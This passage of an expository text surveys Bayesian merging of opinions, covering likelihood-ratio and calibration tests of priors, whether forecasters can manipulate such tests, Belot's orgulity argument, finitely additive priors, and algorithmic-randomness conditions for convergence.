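The error shows up fairly quickly in the ratio, though not in the weights. If the coin is fair, the ratio with the fair-coin rival has about a 98% chance of being above 100 at toss 300.

Rejection at this level doesn't show that the prior will never learn. If the forecaster had also given the fair coin a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the prior would learn the fair coin, but the ratio would still pass 100 after 80 evenly split tosses. The difference between the two priors shows only later, when the ratio levels off at about a million for the prior that includes the fair coin but keeps growing without limit for the one that doesn't.

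A higher threshold allows for small weights. If the prior gives the true process a weight of at least w, then ξ is never less than w · μ, so the chance that R_t ever reaches 1/(wα) is at most α. Each of the forecaster's two coins has weight 1/2, so a ratio of 200 rejects both at the 1% level. Absolute continuity alone doesn't guarantee any such w. It implies that the ratio almost surely converges to a finite value, which may be arbitrarily large. A finite ratio can therefore be evidence that the prior gives the truth less than a certain weight, but it can't refute absolute continuity.

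The choice of rival is a serious limitation when testing a universal prior, because dominance bounds the likelihood ratio of every rival in the prior's class to the prior. For a rival with weight 2⁻³⁰, the bound is about a billion. For example, Solomonoff's prior M doesn't merge strongly with a coin of incomputable bias, but no computable rival can drive the ratio to infinity.

### Calibration

We can check a forecaster's calibration without comparing them to a rival. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a probability near 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

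Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proves that a Bayesian expects to pass this test and many others like it. If a tester selects infinitely many days, by any rule that decides about each day before its outcome is known, then with ξ-probability 1 the difference between the proportion of ones and the average forecast on those days tends to zero.

The proof uses the difference between each selected day's outcome and its forecast, which has an expected value of zero under ξ given the past. Dividing the nth difference by n and summing gives a martingale whose variance never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41, so the sum converges. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the average difference tends to zero.

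If μ ≪ ξ, any event with ξ-probability 1 also has true probability 1. Long-run calibration is such an event, so persistent miscalibration is a sign that the prior excludes the truth. For example, take 200 tosses on which the two-coin forecaster gives forecasts close to 2/3. These forecasts imply about 133 ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, but a fair coin produces about 100.

This kind of miscalibration also provides a rival for the likelihood test, one that copies the two-coin forecaster but lowers each forecast of 2/3 to 5/9. On those tosses, a 1 multiplies the rival's likelihood ratio by 5/6 and a 0 multiplies it by 4/3, so one of each multiplies it by 10/9. The ratio therefore grows exponentially for as long as half of those tosses are ones. Kusum's proof that the reflective mixture is calibrated on every sequence uses similar adjustments. The mixture dominates every such rival,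 which limits the rival's total gain, so the mixture can't stay miscalibrated.

Dawid suggests treating one's prior as tentatively as a statistical program, and modifying or replacing it when the evidence of miscalibration is clear. This advice can't be derived from the prior, which assigns probability zero to such a failure. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, asks what finite record should persuade anyone, since no finite sequence constrains a limit. Dawid concedes that there is no clear logical principle for deciding when to give up a prior, and that the replacement may do no better.

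Dawid also wondered whether some prior might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, shows that none is. For any prior, consider a process that responds to its forecasts. After a forecast p of at most 1/2, a 1 occurs with probability p + 1/2, and after a higher forecast it occurs with probability 1 − p. The true probability never equals the forecast. If the forecaster says 0.3 infinitely often, for example, ones follow 80% of those forecasts. (The reflective mixture doesn't contradict this, because its guarantee gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of each range, while Oakes groups days by the exact forecast.)

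### What a calibrated record leaves open

Suppose the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A forecaster who always assigns probability 1/2 to a 1 is perfectly calibrated, because half of the outcomes are ones, but misses the pattern. A forecaster who correctly predicts every symbol with certainty is also calibrated, so calibration doesn't distinguish the two forecasters.

A tester can detect more failures by checking the forecasts on selected days. If the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, a forecaster who always says 1/2 fails on the odd-numbered days. Foster and Vohra note that this forecaster passes on both odd and even days if the outcomes repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, but fails on days that follow two zeros, when the outcome is always 1. Dawid gives a similar example with Laplace's rule. If each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, the forecasts and the overall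 proportion of ones both tend to 1/2, but about 90% of the symbols that follow a 1 are ones.

A likelihood test can also find these patterns if the tester has thought of a suitable rival model. For the alternating sequence, one such rival assigns probability 0.9 to each symbol differing from the last. Its likelihood ratio grows by a factor of 1.8 with each symbol after the first and passes 100 at the ninth.

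Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging*, prove that notions of calibration are equivalent to notions of merging. For forecasts of the next symbol, weak merging holds exactly when, for each selection rule, the forecaster passes the calibration test with μ-probability 1.

One direction follows from Dawid's theorem applied to μ. On any infinite selection of days, the proportion of ones approaches the average true probability, so forecasts that approach the true probabilities pass the test. For the other direction, suppose that weak merging fails. Then, for some ε > 0, the forecasts have a positive probability of being too low by more than ε infinitely often, or too high by more than ε infinitely often. In that case, they fail the test for a rule that selects exactly the days when they are too low by more than ε, or for one that selects exactly the days when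 they are too high by more than ε.

That rule depends on μ, which the tester doesn't know, and there are uncountably many rules to try. A tester also couldn't apply them all to a single record, because some rule happens to select exactly the days on which a 1 occurs. Testing is more feasible if programs can compute both μ and ξ, because a program can then carry out the revealing rule, with a little slack around ε, so the rule is on the countable list of computable ones. The test is still conclusive only in the limit.

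Passing every rule of this kind doesn't establish absolute continuity. The forecaster whose probability for a fair coin is off by 1/(4√t) at toss t passes them all because it merges weakly, yet absolute continuity fails. The likelihood ratio of the fair coin to this forecaster grows without limit, but it is typically only about 6 after a million tosses.

### Experts who know the test

These tests can work against a prior chosen without regard to them. But an expert protecting a reputation may choose forecasts in order to pass. If the rival will be a fair coin, for example, the expert can forecast a fair coin too, which keeps the ratio at 1 whatever happens.

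Calibration tests have the same weakness. Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (2001) proves that for any countable collection of selection rules, some forecasting method passes them all on every sequence. *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (Smorodinsky, Vohra and Sandroni, 2003) proves a similar result for tests that also group days by the forecast. Neither result requires any knowledge of the process. They are compatible with Oakes's theorem because Lehrer's forecaster knows the rules before choosing a method, whereas Oakes chooses the process after seeing the prior. When tests group days by the forecast, the forecaster has to draw forecasts at random, so that the day's outcome can't depend on the forecast drawn.

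Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that covers every test with a fixed deadline. If an expert who knows the true probabilities passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε, an ignorant expert can pass with at least that probability on every sequence. The proof treats the test as a game between the expert and nature. If the expert knew nature's probabilities, they could report them and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. The minimax theorem then implies that the expert has a single random strategy that does just as well without knowing them.

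Pomatto and colleagues remove the deadline. A tester, Alice, announces a test, and an expert, Bob, then announces a complete prior. Alice may reject it after any finite number of observations, but an honest expert must expect rejection with probability at most ε. Bob's prior has to satisfy Savage's axioms, so it need only be finitely additive. But the axioms do require that one can divide any event into parts of any relative size, so no single infinite sequence can have positive probability. (This excludes priors like Solomonoff's, which give positive probability to individual computable sequences.)

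Whether Alice can expose an ignorant Bob depends on the Blackwell–Dubins property, as Pomatto and colleagues call it. A prior has this property if it merges strongly with every process that is absolutely continuous with respect to it. Every countably additive prior in this setting has it, and so do some others.

If Bob's prior must have the property, a simple test works. Alice rejects his prior if the data begin with a run of ones that had probability at most ε under it. With ε = 0.01, she rejects a fair coin after seven ones and a coin of bias 0.9 after 44. Even if Bob chooses at random from a finite list of priors, she rejects every prior on the list after a long enough run of ones. Alice could use any other sequence in place of the run of ones.

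Without countable additivity, Bob can announce that the ones are certain to continue past any given date but also certain to stop eventually, with fair tosses after the first 0. His prior does this by giving each stopping date probability zero, as in the earlier counterexample to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. It gives probability 1 to every finite run of ones and probability 0 to an endless run, so Alice can't reject it after any finite run of ones without breaking her promise to honest experts. A similar prior exists for every other sequence, so for any data there is a prior Bob could have safely announced. By the minimax theorem, he therefore has a random strategy that passes on every sequence with probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes. The theorem applies because the set of all finitely additive probabilities meets its technical conditions, which the set of countably additive ones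 doesn't.

The feature of a prior that prevents learning also protects Bob from Alice's test. Pomatto and colleagues prove that a prior lacks the Blackwell–Dubins property exactly when it is an average of two different probabilities that agree on every finite string. Bob's prior about the ones averages two such probabilities. Under one, the first 0 is followed by a 1, and under the other it is followed by another 0. Both give probability 1 to every finite run of ones, so no finite amount of data favours either, and the prior never merges with them. When a prior has the property, finite strings approximate the probability of every event, so the probability of a growing string eventually falls below ε, as Alice's test requires.

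Alice's test guarantees only that some finite record would expose Bob, and if the first observation is a 0, he passes whatever he announced. Under countable additivity, stronger tests reject an ignorant expert on all sequences outside a topologically small set. Pomatto and colleagues prove that no such test can cover every prior with the Blackwell–Dubins property. Foster and Vohra add that exposing an ignorant expert can take extremely long, and that the successful tests use forecasts for histories that never occurred. An ignorant expert can pass any test that uses only the forecasts actually made, passes informed experts, and gives its rejections in finite time.

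Limits on computation may help the tester. Foster and Vohra describe a fast test that an ignorant expert could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Comparing two experts can also help. If one knows the true process and neither can predict the other's forecasts, a test that amounts to a likelihood ratio can identify the informed expert within a fixed time. But if neither knows the truth, both can still pass with false forecasts.

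## Whether absolute continuity can be assumed

No finite record can confirm that μ ≪ ξ, so anyone who relies on the Blackwell–Dubins theorem has to assume it. Each Bayesian gives probability 1 to learning the truth about every event that the data would settle, but this doesn't justify the assumption, because that probability comes from the prior whose adequacy is in doubt. Nielsen and Stewart quote the philosopher Clark Glymour, who pointed out that the theorem shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will become certain of the true hypothesis, not that they actually will.

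Nielsen and Stewart also deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. Such a requirement would have to specify which processes a prior must cover, and no prior covers them all. The condition does not measure how close two opinions are, either. It fails if an event has a true probability of one in a million and the forecaster gives it zero, but it can hold if the true probability is 0.99 and the forecaster gives 0.01.

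The philosopher John Earman suggested that agreement about which hypotheses get probability zero might partly define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart answer that absolute continuity would then hold among a community's members by definition, which wouldn't show whether actual scientists satisfy it. A community's members could also agree about which hypotheses get probability zero and be wrong.

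### Priors drawn at random

If absolute continuity were a mild regularity condition, most priors should satisfy it. Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, test this by drawing priors at random. In their picture of a prior as a tree, the simplest method draws each branch probability independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a case that David Freedman worked out in 1966. Their theorem allows many other methods, provided that the branch probabilities drawn along each sequence meet one of two conditions:

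- They have no asymptotic point mass. Let c_n(δ) be the largest chance that the nth branch probability falls in any one interval of width 2δ. The lower limit of c_n(δ) as n grows must tend to zero as δ does.
- Draws far apart in the sequence are nearly independent, and their variance doesn't tend to zero.

Miller and Sanchirico prove that, for any fixed true process that gives every finite string positive probability, with probability 1 the drawn prior and that process are mutually singular and the prior has no chance of merging with it, even weakly. The same holds for two priors drawn independently. "Typical" here means having probability 1 under every method of drawing that meets the conditions.

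In one example, a fair toss sets each of the prior's branch probabilities to 1/3 or 2/3. Even if the true process uses only these two values, the prior is wrong at each branch with probability 1/2, so it is off by 1/3 infinitely often.

The proof first shows that, along any fixed sequence of observations, the randomly drawn branch probabilities almost surely fail to converge to the true ones, which are fixed numbers. Fubini's theorem then implies that, for almost every prior, convergence fails on almost every sequence. Singularity follows from the likelihood ratio Y_t, which converges with μ-probability 1. A positive limit would force the forecasts of the observed symbols to converge to the true probabilities, so the limit must be zero.

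The conditions exclude many populations of people who learn. Suppose everyone uses a version of Laplace's rule, but each person starts with between 1 and 10 imaginary heads and between 1 and 10 imaginary tails. After 1,000 tosses, no two forecasts differ by more than 0.009, whatever the outcomes were. The differences shrink to zero, so this population violates both conditions. The theorem shows that priors with no common structure don't merge, but it doesn't establish how much structure real forecasters share. Miller and Sanchirico accept that some restriction is necessary. They want economists to defend restrictions on beliefs with evidence about human behaviour, instead of presenting them as technicalities.

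The theorem doesn't rule out almost-weak merging either. The first condition holds if the branch probabilities are uniform draws at tosses 2, 4, 8 and so on, and exactly 1/2 at all other tosses. Priors drawn this way don't merge weakly with a fair coin, but their average error tends to zero.

### Sequences that defeat an open-minded forecaster

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) takes a fixed prior and asks how many sequences it fails on. Suppose a forecaster with this prior must judge whether the ones in a binary sequence eventually stop. The forecaster succeeds if, from some point on, its probability that they stop is at least 1/2 when they do stop and below 1/2 when they don't.

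Consider a forecaster who gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin. The other half goes to sequences that consist of n fair tosses followed by zeros forever, where n has probability 2^(−(n+1)). If the last 1 came at toss m and z zeros have followed it, the odds that the ones eventually stop are

2^(z − m) · (2 + 4^(−z)) / 3.

These odds exceed 1 once the run of zeros is longer than m. Suppose the ones come at tosses 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on. Just before toss 16, the forecaster assigns a probability of 98.8% to the ones stopping. After the 1 at toss 16, that probability falls to about 0.0015%. Just before toss 64, it is within one part in a billion of certainty, but toss 64 is also a 1, and these reversals continue forever.

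Belot shows that such sequences are typical in a topological sense. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite string can be extended to one that no sequence in the set begins with. A meagre set is a countable union of such sets, and a property is typical if the sequences without it form a meagre set. Meagre sets can also be described by a game in which two players take turns adding as many symbols as they like to a string. A set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always keeps the resulting infinite sequence out of the set. In the example, the second player can answer any string of length t with t + 1 zeros and a 1, which makes the forecaster change its forecast again. So the set of sequences on which the forecaster succeeds is meagre.

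The result holds for any question that asks whether the sequence belongs to a countable set containing an extension of every finite string, such as the set of periodic sequences. It requires only that the prior be open-minded about the question, meaning that after any data, some continuation would raise the probability of "yes" to at least 1/2 and another would lower it below 1/2. Adding the sequence with ones at powers of four to the prior would fix the failure on that sequence, but the new prior would still fail on typical sequences. Every prior assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails, so any true process that assigns that set positive probability violates absolute continuity.

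Belot objects that Bayesians must be equally certain of success on easy and hard problems. When independent trials have finitely many possible outcomes, a Bayesian learns the true chances if her prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them. This condition is not enough when there are infinitely many outcomes. Freedman proved in 1963 that, for any two hypotheses about the chances, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first, yet a Bayesian who starts with it becomes certain of the second when the first is true. (The earlier result on "diffused" priors avoids this problem by using narrower neighbourhoods, whose members never give any outcome much less than its true probability.) With infinitely many outcomes, a typical prior leads to the truth for only a meagre set of hypotheses, although it too gives probability 1 to success.

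### Whether topological size should guide belief

A fair coin shows a problem with treating typical sequences as likely. With probability 1, its proportion of ones tends to 1/2, but the sequences with this property form a meagre set. In the game, the second player can answer each string of length t with 9t ones and then 90t zeros, which pushes the proportion of ones up to at least 0.9 and then down to at most 0.1. If nobody could rationally give probability 1 to a meagre set, nobody could rationally be certain that a coin is fair. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski et al., 2018) calls such requirements self-defeating because they demand extreme opinions about how observed frequencies behave in the limit.

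The fair coin is a counterexample to a rule that everyone must be modest, but Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that Belot needs only a weaker premise. On their reading, he needs only that it should sometimes be permissible to give positive probability to a typical set of failures, which countably additive Bayesianism never permits. The fair coin is not a counterexample to this weaker premise. Nielsen and Stewart still think the argument lacks an account of when confidence should follow topological size.

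In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger questions both the topology and the ideal of open-mindedness. Topology is a theory of closeness and limits, and he sees no general principle that connects it with degrees of belief. A prior also cannot be open-minded about every question, because it must give some individual sequences probability zero. For example, someone who is sure that a coin has some fixed rational bias will conclude, after seeing one head and one tail, that the sequence never becomes constant. It seems reasonable for them to settle this question about the infinite future after only two tosses.

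Huttegger's main reply is that nobody observes an infinite sequence. Infinite sequences are idealisations of long finite ones, and he prefers Kolmogorov's framework, which starts from propositions that finite observations can distinguish. In the example about ones stopping, we can replace certainty about the limit with a finite statement. If the coin is fair, the chance that a 1 at toss 20 or later is followed by enough zeros in a row to mislead the forecaster is at most one in two million.

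This makes the forecaster's confidence look ordinary, but that confidence still depends on the prior. An opponent who chooses the symbols can mislead the forecaster as often as they like, and the figure of one in two million gives no information about whether such an opponent exists. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, later concedes that standard probability theory can't adequately express the idea that some hypotheses are forever beyond finite investigation, and proposes a nonstandard framework instead.

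The topological and probabilistic notions of size sometimes agree. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of questions for which success has probability one and is also topologically typical. The questions in these classes are close enough to being continuous in the data.

### Priors that are only finitely additive

Adam Elga replied to Belot in 2016 that countable additivity forces this certainty on Bayesians, who can reject that assumption. Nielsen and Stewart compare this with Bruno de Finetti's lottery, which has one ticket for every integer. Someone who considers the lottery fair must give every ticket the same probability. Under countable additivity, the total is then infinite if that probability is positive and zero if it is zero, but it has to be 1. A finitely additive probability can give each ticket zero and still give the whole set probability 1.

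The same device makes a forecaster modest. Suppose the forecaster gives weight 1/2 to the earlier prior about whether the ones stop, and 1/2 to a scenario in which the data are all zeros until a 1 appears at some date d, with further ones at 4d, 16d, 64d and so on. As in de Finetti's lottery, the forecaster is certain within this scenario that d is finite but gives each particular date probability zero. The scenario's probability therefore drops to zero when the first 1 appears. That leaves the forecaster with the earlier prior, which never settles the question on this sequence. So from the start, the forecaster gives probability 1/2 to never settling it.

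A serious drawback of this modesty is that, if the scenario is true, the forecaster becomes certain that it is false as soon as the first 1 appears, and stays certain. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) raises this kind of objection to the proposals of Elga and of Nielsen and Stewart, on the grounds that they support probabilities that converge to certainty in a falsehood. A countably additive forecaster gives such convergence probability zero.

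Nielsen and Stewart also prove that any probabilities for finite strings can be extended to a finitely additive prior that gives probability 1 to every topologically typical set. They count such a prior as modest because it would give positive probability to any typical set of failures, but it has no such set. Apart from a meagre set, every event in the theory is the event that the sequence begins with a string from some list of finite strings. On all but a meagre set of sequences, a finite number of observations either produces a listed string or rules out every string on the list. The prior gives meagre sets probability 0, so its probability for the event then becomes 1 or 0, whichever is correct. It therefore gives probability 1 to its own success, as every countably additive prior does. It also gives probability 1 to the proportion of ones having no limit, even if it forecasts every toss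 as fair.

Without countable additivity, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem can fail too, as the earlier example of ones that might stop at any date showed. Some merely finitely additive priors do learn, however, and Michael Nielsen tried in 2021 to characterise those that learn "almost uniformly". This means that for every ε > 0, there is an event of probability below ε outside which the forecaster's probabilities approach the truth at a common rate. Nielsen claimed that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient:

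- Approximation: for every event and every ε > 0, some event that finitely many observations settle differs from it with probability below ε.
- Countable additivity on conditional hitting times: for every event and threshold, the chance that the event's probability ever exceeds the threshold is the sum of the chances that it first does so at each date.

*Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) proves that both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Nielsen's proof finds a separate exceptional event for each level of accuracy, whereas almost-uniform convergence needs one event that works for all levels. Under countable additivity, one can choose exceptional events with probabilities below ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, and their union has probability below ε. Under finite additivity alone, that union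 can have a much higher probability, just as the lottery's tickets each have probability 0 but together have probability 1.

Khan and colleagues' counterexample meets both conditions and converges to the truth with probability 1, but not almost uniformly. For each level of accuracy, there is a small event outside which the forecaster reaches that level by some date, but no single small event works for every level. They also give merely finitely additive priors that converge almost uniformly, so countable additivity is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of learning. They leave open whether Nielsen's two conditions imply convergence with probability 1, but state a further "diagonal" condition that a repaired criterion would require.

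### Agreement about randomness, and bets between forecasters

A different response is to keep countable additivity and look for a more intelligible assumption that leads to merging. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, considers two people with computable priors, μ and ξ. Suppose every sequence random for μ is also random for ξ. Then their opinions about the whole future merge with μ-probability 1. This holds for all the main definitions of algorithmic randomness except weak 1-randomness, which is one of the weakest. Random sequences obey statistical laws such as the law of large numbers, so Zaffora Blando interprets the assumption as agreement about which overall regularities to expect in nature.

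For Martin-Löf randomness, this follows from earlier results. By Levin's theorem, the ratio of Solomonoff's M to ξ stays bounded on every ξ-random sequence. Since M dominates μ, the ratio of μ to ξ also stays bounded, so Y_t does not tend to zero. The μ-random sequences have μ-probability 1, so the likelihood-ratio test gives μ ≪ ξ.

Agreement about randomness is thus a way to secure absolute continuity. It can't be an alternative if both people give every finite string positive probability, because strong merging then requires absolute continuity. But Zaffora Blando's condition makes the commitment easier to understand. If one person is certain that a coin has bias 1/3 and another is certain that it has bias 2/3, no sequence is random for both, because they expect different proportions of ones. Someone who gives each bias probability 1/2 accepts as random every sequence that is random for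 either of them.

Vovk shows what follows if two forecasters' predictions fail to merge, without assuming absolute continuity or a true process. At each step, both forecasters announce probabilities for the entire future, and a sceptic bets against each of them separately. Vovk constructs a betting strategy with which, on every sequence, either the total variation distance between the forecasts tends to zero or the sceptic becomes infinitely rich against at least one forecaster.

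The strategy extends the earlier bets on single observations to long blocks. Whenever the two forecasts differ appreciably about the whole future, they also do so about some finite block, and the sceptic bets on that block. For example, if one forecaster is certain that a coin's bias is 0.5 and the other that it is 0.5001, the affinity between their forecasts falls to 1/2 over about 139 million tosses. A bet on a block of that length multiplies the product of the sceptic's two capitals by four, whatever the outcome. After ten such blocks, at least one capital has grown by a factor of more than 1,000.

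Vovk's theorem shows, without an assumption about priors, that if two forecasters' predictions do not merge, a sceptic betting against them will discredit at least one. This is a weaker guarantee. The sceptic may discredit both forecasters, and two forecasters who agree from the start may both be wrong without this strategy ever exposing them. Knowing whether a prior will learn a process still requires an assumption about the process.

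### Whether nature is computable

The most general assumption proposed is that the true process is computable, which guarantees that Solomonoff's prior satisfies absolute continuity. Sterkenburg describes this as a commitment to something like a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that nature is computable, and finds it hard to evaluate. Data can't settle whether the claim is true, since every finite record is the beginning of some computable sequence. Sterkenburg also quotes Schervish's remark that nature may not share the computational limits of statisticians.

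The reply that statisticians have only computable methods anyway doesn't make the assumption more plausible. It changes the aim from learning the true process to matching the best available method, and by the diagonal argument no computable method can match all the others.

Whether absolute continuity holds also depends on which probabilities one calls the true ones. In the earlier example, a coin's bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coin is then tossed repeatedly. M's probabilities for the entire future merge strongly with those of someone who knows only how the bias was drawn, but almost surely not with those of someone who also knows its value, although both are predicting the same tosses. For the next toss alone, M's forecasts approach those of both people in the long run.
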